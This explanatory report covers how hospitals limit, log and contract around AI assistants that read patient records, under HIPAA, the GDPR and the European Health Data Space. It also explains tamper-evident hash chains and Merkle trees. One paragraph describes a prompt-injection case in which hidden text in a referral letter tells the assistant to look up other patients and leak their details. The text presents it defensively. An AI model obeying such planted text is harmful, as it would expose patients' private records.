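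The rule does not apply when an organisation discloses PHI to a health care provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for treatment. If the surgeon asks another hospital for the patient's file, neither the surgeon nor the hospital has to work out which pages are needed. Disclosures to the patient, uses the patient has authorized and some legal duties are also exempt.

The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests but not uses, and a surgeon who reads the hospital's own chart is using it. For uses, the hospital must decide which staff need which kinds of information, and it can reasonably decide that doctors need the whole chart of anyone they are treating. The assistant's supplier is not a health care provider, so on a plain reading, sending it the chart falls outside the exception even though the purpose is treatment. The hospital could argue that the supplier stands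 in for the surgeon, who may see the whole chart. That argument might work when the surgeon wants a summary of the whole chart, but it is much weaker when the surgeon wants one potassium result.

The GDPR reaches a similar result more directly. Under Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Article 25 requires the hospital to build this principle into its systems, so that by default they expose only the data necessary for each purpose. If the Lyon hospital's software can find the potassium result and send only that, the hospital would struggle to defend sending the rest of the record.

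The word "adequate" matters too. If the surgeon asks whether it is safe to operate, the assistant may also need the patient's kidney function, medications and heart tracing. An assistant that sees too little could give a confident wrong answer. One way to handle this is to release data in stages:

1. The surgeon opens one patient's chart and asks a question.
2. Software inside the hospital works out which kinds of data the question needs and checks that the surgeon may see them.
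3. It sends only those data to the model.
4. If the model needs more, it asks for another kind of data, and the software checks again.

Limiting how much of a record the model reads is harder when the task is a summary, because the model has to read a note to find out whether it matters. The hospital can leave out whole categories, such as psychiatric notes, unless the doctor asks for them. It can also run the model on its own servers, which reduces the number of companies that receive the data but not the amount the model reads.

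The sepsis alarm needs only a few kinds of data, such as temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, but it needs them for every inpatient, so a sensible limit would restrict the fields it reads. If the supplier also wants the notes, the hospital should ask how accurate the alarm is with and without them. A tiny improvement might not justify sending out every inpatient's notes.

### Access by role

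Hospitals mostly enforce these limits through role-based access control. An administrator defines roles such as surgeon, ward nurse and receptionist, gives each role a set of permissions, and assigns each staff member to one. A receptionist might see appointments but not laboratory results. Some systems also check whether the user is treating the patient, for example by looking up which ward the patient is on.

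Access roles protect patients only if someone keeps the roles up to date. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre, near Lisbon, €400,000. Its system had 985 active accounts with a doctor's access, but the hospital had only 296 doctors.

An AI assistant can let staff bypass limits on what each role may see if it reads charts through its own account, which can open all of them. A receptionist who can't open laboratory results could ask the assistant for them. Computer scientists call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. To prevent this, the hospital should let the assistant retrieve only what both it and the person asking are allowed to see. SMART on FHIR, a common standard for connecting apps to EHRs, includes permissions narrow enough to cover just one patient's laboratory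 results, although not every record system supports them.

Narrow permissions also limit the damage if someone tricks the assistant. A referral letter from outside the hospital could contain hidden text telling the assistant to look up other patients and include their details in its answer. If the assistant could open only the current patient's chart, it would be unable to look up the others even if it tried to follow the instruction.

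### Breaking the glass

Access roles cannot cover every need. If a visitor collapses in a corridor, the nearest doctor may work in a department that normally has no access to that person's chart. Many systems therefore have an emergency override, known as break-the-glass. The system displays a warning, prompts the doctor for a reason, opens the chart and records the override for later review. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining electronic PHI in an emergency but does not prescribe break-the-glass. When a patient's vital interests require it, the EHDS will allow doctors to see parts of the record that the patient has restricted.

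Because the override relies on later review, it protects patients only if staff use it rarely enough for someone to check. For their 2006 paper *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg examined a month of logs from hospitals in central Norway. Of the 12,258 users, 43% had used the override, and staff had opened the records of 54% of the 99,352 patients this way. The log held more than 295,000 overrides, or nearly 10,000 a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken about 20 people eight hours every day. Many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases of no use to a reviewer. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception, and that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse.

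Most of the staff probably needed the charts, and the ordinary permissions were too narrow for the way they worked, so these figures don't show that staff were snooping. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the more informative reasons to work out which permissions to change.

The study is twenty years old and covers one region, and comparable recent counts are hard to find. New counts would also need careful interpretation, because many American hospitals leave most charts open to clinical staff and put the warning only on sensitive ones, such as those of psychiatric patients, celebrities and colleagues. A hospital like that could report very few overrides because it restricts few charts.

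A hospital should not let an AI assistant "break the glass", or override the restriction on a chart, by itself. A doctor's stated reason for an override is useful because the doctor is accountable for it, whereas a language model could produce a plausible reason for every chart in the hospital. If a doctor overrides the restriction, the assistant could share the doctor's access to that patient's chart until the doctor closes it. The sepsis alarm should not use the override. If it regularly needs restricted data, managers should openly decide to grant that access and write it into the alarm's permissions.

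### What the supplier's contract must say

Technical limits inside the hospital don't control data that the supplier has already received, so the hospital depends on a contract for that data. HIPAA requires a business associate agreement, with contents mostly set by 45 CFR 164.504(e), and Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with every processor.

| | Business associate agreement (HIPAA) | Processor contract (GDPR) |
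|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Must list them. The supplier may generally do only what the hospital could, plus its own administration if the contract allows | The supplier acts only on the hospital's documented instructions |
| Subcontractors | Must accept the same restrictions as the supplier | Need the hospital's written approval and must accept the same duties |
| Retention | No set limit during the contract | Must state how long the processing lasts; the GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary |
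| Breach notice | Supplier must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days | Supplier must tell the hospital without undue delay |
| End of contract | Return or destroy the data if feasible; otherwise keep protecting them | Delete or return the data, as the hospital chooses, unless the law requires the supplier to keep them |
| Inspection | Supplier opens its books to HHS | Supplier allows audits by the hospital |

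An AI supplier can hold patient data in more places than the hospital expects. The assistant's prompts and answers contain PHI, and copies may remain in error logs, backups and the files the supplier keeps to investigate abuse. A contract that only requires the supplier to delete "the medical record" might not cover any of these. The HIPAA wording that PHI be returned or destroyed "if feasible" is also risky, because a supplier that had trained a model on the data could say it can't remove them. A hospital that hasn't agreed to training should expressly prohibit it in the contract.

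The company that sells the assistant often rents its language model from another company, which may run it in a third company's data centre. Under HIPAA, the hospital signs only with the supplier, and each company has to bind the next by contract. The Ohio hospital might never learn that its supplier had switched model companies. In Lyon, the supplier would have to tell the hospital about the change and give it a chance to object, even if the hospital had given general approval for subcontractors. French law also requires companies that host health data for a hospital to be certified.

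Under HIPAA, the supplier has up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach, and the hospital then has up to 60 more to tell patients, unless the supplier is legally its agent. A patient could therefore wait four months. The Lyon hospital must normally notify its supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning about a breach, and must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Either hospital can negotiate faster notice from its supplier, such as within 24 hours, and an Ohio hospital has more reason to because HIPAA allows its supplier up to 60 days.

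When a supplier misuses data, HHS can penalise it directly for many violations. The hospital may also have to pay if the supplier was acting as its agent, which depends largely on how much control the hospital had over the work. A supplier that handles PHI for a hospital is a business associate under HIPAA even if it refuses to sign an agreement. But a hospital that hands over PHI without an agreement breaks the law even if nothing leaks. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle such a case. It had given the X-ray films of 17,300 patients to a company that was going to digitise them and keep the silver they contained.

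If a hospital and its supplier are both responsible for damage to a patient, Article 82 of the GDPR lets the patient claim the full amount from either one, leaving the two to divide the cost between them. The supplier is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the hospital's lawful instructions.

A signed contract is weak evidence that the supplier follows it. A large hospital can send auditors, but a small clinic will usually have to accept an AI company's standard terms and security certificates. HHS's proposed changes to the Security Rule would help a little by making suppliers verify in writing every year that they have the required technical safeguards. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), HHS has moved its target date for those changes to July 2027 and will probably adopt only some of them.

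The contract can also determine whether sharing a record is legal. If a nurse pastes a chart into a consumer chatbot whose maker has no agreement with the hospital, the hospital has probably disclosed PHI unlawfully. The patient could paste in the same chart without anyone violating HIPAA.

### The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026

New federal rules will make it easier for patients to send their records to such companies. On 19 November 2026, HHS published amendments to the HIPAA Privacy Rule (91 FR 74848). They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. HHS had proposed them in January 2021 to involve patients more in their own care and remove obstacles to coordinating it.

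Hospitals have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes the same deadline as 180 days after the effective date, which is 18 July, a Sunday, if counted exactly. Hospitals have longer to update existing supplier contracts. The latest date is 18 January 2028, or earlier if the contract comes up for renewal or amendment after the compliance date, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*. That article was written with AI, so a hospital should check the date in the rule itself.

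Under the best-known change, a hospital will have to answer a patient's request for their own record as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, instead of the current 30. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it tells the patient in writing within the first 15 days why it needs longer and when it will finish. The deadline applies even if the record is on paper in an archive or on a supplier's server, so the Ohio hospital needs to know how quickly its AI supplier can return any part of a patient's record.

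Patients will pay nothing to view or download their electronic records through a portal or app. Hospitals may still charge for some copies, such as those on paper, but must publish their fees. They may not demand burdensome proof of identity when an easier check is practicable. The rule prohibits requiring notarised requests or visits in person, for example, according to HIPAA Path. Clinics will also no longer have to ask patients to sign for the notice of privacy practices. HHS expects the package to cost about $784 million in the first year and to save about $798 million, Gayed reports.

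Two new definitions matter for AI:

- An "electronic health record" covers what clinicians and their staff create, gather, manage and consult. Pennic reports that it includes images, laboratory results and billing data, and extends to clinicians who treat the patient only indirectly. An AI summary that doctors consult would seem to fall within it too.
- A "personal health application" is one that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Pennic's examples include apps that fetch records for patients through TEFCA, the national network for exchanging them.

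A broad definition of an EHR lets patients have more of their records sent to others, because a federal court held in 2020 that a patient's right to direct a copy to a third party covered only electronic copies from an EHR. The definition of a personal health app determines whether a request counts as the patient's own. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that the right of access now expressly includes receiving records through such an app, if the hospital can produce them in the right form. A product that acts for a healthcare organisation doesn't qualify.

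HIPAA can cover a company in one role but not in another. Suppose the supplier of the Ohio hospital's assistant also launches a consumer app. The supplier is a business associate when the assistant summarises a chart for the surgeon. If the patient connects the app to the same chart, the supplier receives a second copy, which HIPAA does not protect unless the supplier offers the app on the hospital's behalf. The supplier should keep the two copies apart because its contract with the hospital still restricts the first.

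The amendments also let covered entities coordinate an individual's care by sharing PHI without authorization. Under the new 45 CFR 164.506(c)(6), recipients can include social services agencies, community organisations and home care providers. Gayed gives the example of a patient with diabetes who misses appointments because of a housing problem. The insurer's care manager could now discuss the case with a housing agency without wondering whether HIPAA allowed it.

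It is less clear whether HHS also changed the minimum necessary rule. The 2021 proposal included an exception for care coordination, as the law firm Fenwick noted before the final rule came out. A hospital should check the amended section 164.502(b) before relying on that exception. HHS designed the proposed exception for disclosures to insurers and providers, so it would not have covered a housing agency or let the Ohio hospital send whole charts to an AI supplier. If an AI tool drafts a referral to a housing agency, someone should check that it describes the housing problem and leaves out details such as the patient's HIV status. Many such agencies are not covered entities, so HIPAA will often stop applying once they have the information.

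### What protects the data after they leave HIPAA

If a patient asks a hospital to send their record to an app, the hospital is generally not liable under HIPAA for what the app's company does with it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers electronic health records that companies outside HIPAA keep for consumers.

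In *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), the FTC said that a "breach" under its Health Breach Notification Rule includes sharing sensitive health information without the user's permission, as well as hacking. The rule covers an app if it can draw information from several sources, such as the user and a fitness tracker. It would probably cover an AI app that connects to hospital records. It is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot into which someone pastes a laboratory report, particularly if the chatbot can't fetch data from anywhere else.

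The FTC first enforced the rule after issuing that statement, in February 2023, when GoodRx, a prescription discount company, agreed to pay $1.5 million over claims that it had shared users' health information with advertisers such as Facebook. In 2024 the FTC wrote its broad reading of "breach" into the rule. But the rule mainly requires companies to report breaches. It has no equivalent of the minimum necessary standard, and a company that gets its users' permission to share their records or train on them has no breach to report.

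Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares health data beyond what it needs to provide the service, and lets consumers sue. A bill in Congress would create rules like HIPAA's for data from health apps and wearable devices. A Senate committee approved it in summer 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, according to *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* (Johnson, 2026).

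A patient in Lyon who uses the same app loses less protection, because the GDPR normally applies to the app's company too. The company would usually need the patient's explicit consent. The patient could later withdraw that consent and ask the company to delete the record.

There is a good case for making American records easier to move even without such a law. Kristen Valdes, who runs a company that connects patients with their records, told a conference in November that she had used more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. She said her daughter had been put in danger because hospitals' systems had not shared a warning about treatment. Valdes's company stands to gain from the new rule, and this is one family's experience, but anyone who sees many specialists could plausibly face the same problem. An AI app that could read all of a patient's records together might catch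 a conflict that no single hospital would see.

Hospitals should not use the weaker protection outside HIPAA as a reason to obstruct these requests, because patients are entitled to their own records and some will have good reasons to share them. It would be better for Congress to regulate the companies that receive the data. Until it does, hospitals can tell patients, before they connect an app, that HIPAA will not cover the app's copy.

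Patients can also limit what they send. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain a potassium result can type in the number and leave out their name. If they connect an app to their full record instead, the minimum necessary rule does not restrict what the hospital releases, because it exempts disclosures to the patient. The company behind a free chatbot could then hold the old psychiatric notes that the hospital had kept from the surgeon's assistant.

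## What access logs contain, what the law requires and how tampering is detected

A hospital that limits its AI assistant to one potassium result may later have to prove that the limit worked. A patient might ask whether the assistant also read old psychiatric notes. The hospital can answer only if its software recorded what the assistant opened, the hospital still has the entries, and nobody has changed them.

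### Access logs, audit trails, provenance and audits

Suppose the assistant writes in a summary that the patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The access log shows that the surgeon and the assistant opened the chart at 9:14. The audit trail also shows that a nurse corrected the medication list at 9:40 and that an administrator had widened the assistant's permissions the week before.

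A provenance record describes where a piece of data came from. For the summary, it would list the software that drafted it, the discharge letter that mentioned warfarin and the doctor who signed the summary. In a compliance audit, auditors examine whether the hospital followed its rules. They might pick a hundred log entries and check whether each person had a reason to open the chart.

If the patient has never taken warfarin, the hospital can use the provenance record to find the letter with the mistake, which an access log alone would not reveal. If someone leaked the chart to a newspaper, the hospital would need the access log, since reading a chart does not change it and the provenance record is therefore little help.

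### One log entry, field by field

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a format for log entries called AuditEvent and a separate format for provenance. The table shows a simplified, invented entry for the surgeon's request in Ohio, using field names from FHIR's fourth release.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type, subtype | REST, read | A program requested one item through the record system's interface |
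| action | R | It read the item and did not create, change or delete anything |
| recorded | 2026-12-02, 09:14:07, UTC−5 | When the system wrote the entry |
| outcome | 0 | The request succeeded |
| purposeOfEvent | TREAT | The stated purpose was treatment |
| agent (first) | Surgeon 358, requestor: true | The person who asked |
| agent (second) | Chart assistant, requestor: false | The software that fetched the result |
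| source | Main record server | The system that wrote the entry |
| entity (first) | Patient 70412 | Whose record it was |
| entity (second) | Laboratory result 99173 | What the assistant opened |

The entry needs to name both the surgeon and the assistant, so that an investigator can tell who asked for the result and that software read it.

The entry records the result's identification number but not the potassium value. A log that repeated clinical data would be a second copy of the record, perhaps with weaker protection. Even without clinical data, log entries can be sensitive, because a psychiatrist's name beside a patient's number suggests why the patient came.

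Software often fills in "treatment" automatically, so the purpose field may not reflect the surgeon's actual reason. The entry also does not show which version of the model ran or what output it gave the surgeon. Recording those details would require an AI event log.

FHIR makes few of these fields compulsory. An entry must record its type, the time, at least one agent, whether that agent made the request, and the system that wrote the entry. Identifying the patient is optional. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a hospital that its logs follow FHIR even if they don't record whose chart the assistant opened.

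Other standards fill some of these gaps:

- ISO 27789, an international standard for audit trails in EHRs, sets out which events should produce an entry and what the entry should contain.
- ASTM E2147, an American specification, covers the content of audit logs and of logs of disclosures to outsiders. US rules for certifying EHR software refer to it.
- Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that promotes the common use of standards, publishes several audit "profiles". Its Audit Trail and Node Authentication profile describes how different systems send entries securely to a central store. Its Basic Audit Log Patterns specify how to fill in AuditEvent for common actions, including how to name the patient.

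IHE also has a profile for synchronizing clocks. If the assistant's server ran four minutes slow, the combined log would show the assistant reading the potassium result before the surgeon asked for it.

### What HIPAA requires

The main American requirement is 45 CFR 164.312(b), in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*. It requires covered entities and business associates to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI, but it does not specify which events or fields to log. The supplier is a business associate, so it must also log activity on its own servers.

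The same section requires a unique name or number for each user. If two nurses share a login, the log cannot show which of them opened a chart. It is less clear whether this rule covers the assistant, because the general standard on access refers to "persons or software programs" but HIPAA defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access. A hospital should still give the assistant its own identity, or the log will attribute the assistant's reading to the person whose account it used.

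Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) also requires hospitals to have procedures for regularly reviewing records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports. HIPAA does not define "regularly", but HHS has penalised organisations that failed to review their logs.

HHS deliberately left these duties vague. According to its *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, the rule is meant to suit organisations of every size, and each chooses its measures based on its size, its systems, the cost and the risks to its data. A small clinic might reasonably log less than a hospital with ten thousand staff. But a large hospital could leave out of its logs which item a user opened and still argue that it had complied.

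HIPAA has no express rule against tampering with logs, but there is a good argument that its protections for PHI cover them. A log entry that identifies a patient of the hospital is generally PHI itself, and section 164.312(c) requires organisations to protect electronic PHI from improper alteration or destruction. The rule also calls for an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data, but this is only "addressable", so a hospital may use a reasonable alternative if it documents why the mechanism does not suit it.

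### Whether hospitals must keep logs for six years

HHS explains that section 164.316 of the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers documentation, requires an organisation to keep its written security policies, and its records of any action the rule requires it to document, for six years from when they were created or last in effect, whichever is later. Hospitals often hear that HIPAA requires them to keep access logs for six years, and the figure comes from this section.

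The six-year retention requirement probably does not cover every log entry. The audit controls standard requires a mechanism that records activity, but it does not explicitly require the hospital to "document" each time someone opens a chart. A hospital with a written policy of deleting entries after two years must keep that policy for six years after replacing it, but the rule does not clearly require it to keep the entries that long. An access log is arguably documentation because it is a record of activity, and HHS does not seem to have settled the question.

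Some log entries become documentation. Hospitals must document security incidents and their outcomes, so if a receptionist looked up a neighbour's chart, the hospital should keep the relevant entries with its incident report for six years.

Six years is still a sensible period for a hospital to choose. HHS can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation, and a hospital that has deleted its logs may be unable to defend itself. State law or a lawsuit may also require it to keep them. Storage is a weak reason to delete them early. If a hospital recorded a million entries a day at one kilobyte each, six years of logs would take up about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. (Backups and fast searching would cost more.)

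### The January 2025 proposal

HHS's proposed changes to the Security Rule would make the logging duty much more specific. A new standard for "audit trail and system log controls" would require hospitals and suppliers to record activity in real time, monitor it for signs of unauthorised access and alert staff. The recorded activity would expressly include opening, copying, changing and deleting electronic PHI. Organisations would have to test these controls at least once a year. Their own policies would still set the retention period, so the proposal would not create a six-year rule for log entries either.

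HHS (2025) argued that the proposal would not substantially change most existing obligations because it mainly spelled out what the rule already implied. This argument is more convincing for HHS's example of listing all computer equipment, which any serious risk analysis would need, than for real-time monitoring. Many small clinics would have to buy a service to monitor in real time.

None of this is in force. HHS has moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the July 2027 target is only an estimate and that HHS has not explained the delay. The law firm suggests that HHS may still be considering the more than 4,000 public comments or may want to narrow the proposal.

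Several companies that sell compliance products have nevertheless described the changes online as final. The proposed timetable allows 60 days for a final rule to take effect and another 180 for compliance, so even if HHS published the rule on 1 July 2027, hospitals would not have to comply until late February 2028.

### Certified record systems in the United States

HIPAA regulates the hospital and its contractors, but a separate federal programme, run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) within HHS, sets requirements for EHR software. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, so the major products are certified.

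The certification criteria on logs are more demanding than HIPAA. Certified software must record actions on health information by default, using a list of items drawn from ASTM E2147. It may let only a limited set of users switch the log off. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log. Another criterion requires it to produce a report that staff can sort, covering a chosen period.

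These requirements nearly disappeared after ONC proposed in December 2025 to cut 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), a presentation on the plan, lists "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and "audit report(s)" among the criteria to be removed, along with access control, emergency access and encryption on users' devices. HIPAA would still have applied to hospitals, but it would not have filled the gap, because it does not specify what a log must contain or directly bind a company that only sells software.

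The final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, is much narrower than ONC's original plan (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It removes 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The audit criteria appear to have survived, since *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that ONC kept every privacy and security requirement. Gayed writes for investors, so a hospital choosing software should check this against the table of removed and revised criteria that accompanies ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026.

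Gayed also reports that the rule drops the requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a predictive model was built and tested. Certified software would still have to record that someone opened a chart, but it would no longer have to provide this information about AI models that use the chart.

Certification may soon have to deal with more AI tools that connect from outside the EHR. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants future requirements to go beyond read-only connections and mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. An EHR can log each request such a tool makes, but once the data reach the supplier's servers, only the supplier's logs can show who opened them there.

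### Accountability and security under the GDPR

The GDPR does not expressly require access logs either. Under Article 5(2), a controller must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. One of those principles is data minimisation. If the Lyon hospital claims that the assistant reads only what each question needs, a log of what the assistant read is the obvious evidence.

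Article 32 requires controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the available technology and its cost. It mentions encryption, the continuing integrity and confidentiality of systems, and regular testing. A large hospital that could not tell who had opened a patient's chart would find it very hard to argue that its security was appropriate.

The GDPR also limits logging, because a log contains personal data about patients and staff. A hospital must have a reason for each field and cannot keep entries indefinitely. France's data protection authority generally recommends keeping logs for six months to a year, and accepts up to three years in some cases. Without a specific reason, a French hospital would struggle to defend keeping its logs for six years, as an American hospital might.

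### The European logging component

The European Health Data Space will set a minimum for what EHR software records. The regulation, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a "European logging software component" in each system. For every access event or group of events, the component must record at least:

- the healthcare provider or other individuals who accessed the data
- the specific person or persons who did so
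- the categories of data
- the date and time
- where the data came from.

The software must also include tools for reviewing the log or let the hospital connect its own. If it stores personal health data, it must support different retention periods for different kinds of data.

These duties fall on the manufacturer. Before selling the system, the manufacturer must test the component in an official digital testing environment and add the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. A hospital that modifies the system in a way that might affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. The staff in Lyon should therefore think carefully before altering the component to make the system run faster.

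The component does not have to cover laboratory results until March 2031. Before then, the GDPR and French law determine whether the hospital must log the surgeon's potassium request. After that, patients will be able to see who has opened those results, and according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), the hospital must keep this information available for at least three years after each access. The French authority usually recommends a shorter period of one year or less.

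The required log fields suit access by people better than access by software. The regulation defines the logging component as recording access by "health professionals or other individuals", but a sepsis alarm can check a patient's record without any individual asking it to. The regulation does apply the same requirements, with the necessary changes, to AI systems whose makers claim that they are interoperable with EHR systems, but it does not specify those changes.

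Another weakness is that one entry can cover a "group of events", which on a generous reading could mean everything the alarm read in one night. HL7 Europe's *EHDS Annex II*, part of a draft guide to using FHIR for European health data, restates the rule as covering "every access event" and leaves out the groups. A log kept that way would be more useful, but manufacturers must follow the regulation's own wording.

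The list also leaves out the purpose of access, whether the user viewed or exported the data, and any means of detecting tampering. The European Commission could address these omissions in the common specifications it must adopt by 26 March 2027, which may cover security and integrity. An entry in AuditEvent format could hold the extra fields.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An administrator with enough access can usually edit a log as easily as any other file. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

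Each entry in the log stores a hash calculated from the previous hash and the entry itself:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry numbered i, h(i−1) is the hash stored with the entry before it, and H is the hash function. The first entry has nothing before it, so the calculation starts from an agreed value such as zero.

This is easy to check by hand with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. In this example, each entry is only the staff number of someone who opened a patient's chart: first a nurse (204), then a receptionist with no good reason to look (417), then the surgeon (358).

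| Entry | Staff number | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 7 × 0 + 204 = 204 | 204 |
| 2 | 417 | 7 × 204 + 417 = 1,845 | 845 |
| 3 | 358 | 7 × 845 + 358 = 6,273 | 273 |

The receptionist has a friend in the computer department, who changes entry 2 from 417 to 358 so that the surgeon seems to have opened the chart twice. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 786 for entry 2, but the stored hash is 845. If the friend changes the stored hash to 786 as well, entry 3 no longer fits, because its hash should now be 860 and the log still has 273. To hide one change, the friend has to recalculate every later hash. (This toy function is far too weak for real use. The friend could replace 417 with 1417 and leave every hash the same.)

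Someone who controls the whole log can do all that recalculation in moments. The altered log would be consistent and end in 860, so only a person who had kept a copy of the original final hash, 273, would know it had changed.

Deleting the end of the log is easier still. If the friend removes entry 3, the first two entries and their hashes remain correct and show no sign that a third existed. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that anyone who holds a later entry can detect such a deletion. The hospital therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone its administrators do not control, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service, which certifies that data existed at a certain time.

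Bindschaedler and colleagues built a log of this kind for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using other software. They published its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. In their tests, which used mostly artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without false alarms. It also detected every attempt to show different people different versions of the log. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

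At those rates, protecting all 223,840 records from the intensive-care model in Bern would have taken about 11 seconds of computing time, 115 megabytes and $5. A hospital would spend much more on installing and maintaining the system, but the calculations cost too little to be a reason not to use it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, so most hospitals would not need the blockchain. If both sides have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A public ledger is most useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. The hospital and its supplier could avoid that problem by naming an auditor in their contract.

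The hashes also don't protect entries logged since the last one was sent. If the hospital sends a hash every hour, on the hour, an intruder who takes control at 10:59 can rewrite almost an hour of entries before the next one goes out. Sending hashes more often shortens this period but cannot eliminate it.

A hash chain cannot make a log complete or accurate. If the assistant read charts from a backup database that had no logging, the chain would be intact but those reads would be missing from the log. If a nurse used a colleague's login, the log would show the wrong name and the chain would still be intact. A hospital should therefore first make sure that every route to the data produces an entry with the right identity, and then protect those entries against changes.

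### Proving one entry among a million

A simple hash chain makes it hard for outsiders to check a single entry. Suppose a patient's lawyer wants to check that one entry in a log of a million is genuine, and an auditor holds the log's final hash. The lawyer would have to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end, which would require seeing entries about other patients.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

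1. The software calculates a hash for each entry.
2. It combines the hashes of A and B into one new hash, and those of C and D into another.
3. It combines these two into a single hash called the root, and sends the root to the auditor.

To prove that C is in the log, the hospital gives the lawyer C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B, but not the other three entries themselves. The lawyer hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and then combines that with the hash of A and B. If the result matches the auditor's root, C was in the log when the hospital sent the root, and nobody has changed C since.

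Two hashes were enough for four entries because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes left. Twenty steps are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so the hospital can prove one entry among a million with about 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 20 of them take up 640 bytes. A log twice as long would need only one more hash.

This proof works only for entries that exist, so a patient cannot use the tree to find out whether the hospital failed to record an access.

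### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Tamper-evident logs seem to conflict with the GDPR, which lets people have their data erased in some circumstances and forbids organisations to keep identifiable data longer than necessary. If the Lyon hospital deletes an old entry from a hash chain, nobody can recalculate that entry's hash. An auditor can still verify the later entries if the hospital keeps the stored hash, but may be unable to tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide something.

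The right to erasure in Article 17 does not apply where the hospital needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. So a patient usually can't make the hospital erase an access log that it still needs for security. A nurse who looked at a neighbour's chart usually can't either, even though the entry is also the nurse's personal data. HIPAA gives patients no general right to erasure, so the Ohio hospital hardly faces a conflict between erasing data and keeping logs.

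Lyon still has to delete entries when their retention period ends. The simplest way is to start a new chain each month and later delete the whole month, keeping only its final hash. The European Health Data Space requires EHR software to support different retention periods, and this method works less well if entries with different periods share a chain. The hospital could keep a separate chain for each period.

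Another solution is to keep the details out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a system that encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately. The chain holds only a hash of the content and a few basic facts, such as the time and the tool used. The hospital could then delete the content and leave the chain intact. It would also have to encrypt staff and patient numbers with the content, or they would remain in the chain after deletion.

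Some systems erase data by destroying its encryption key, which is useful when copies remain in backups. That would not work for a single event in this design, because the software calculates each event's key from one master secret and could calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated keys this way so that an operator could show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. To erase single entries by destroying keys, a hospital would need to give each entry its own random key.

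Someone could still identify the patient from the hash that remains after an entry's content is deleted. If the entry contained only a time, a staff number and a patient number, a person who knew the first two could hash it with each of a million possible patient numbers and see which result matched. This would take an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content.

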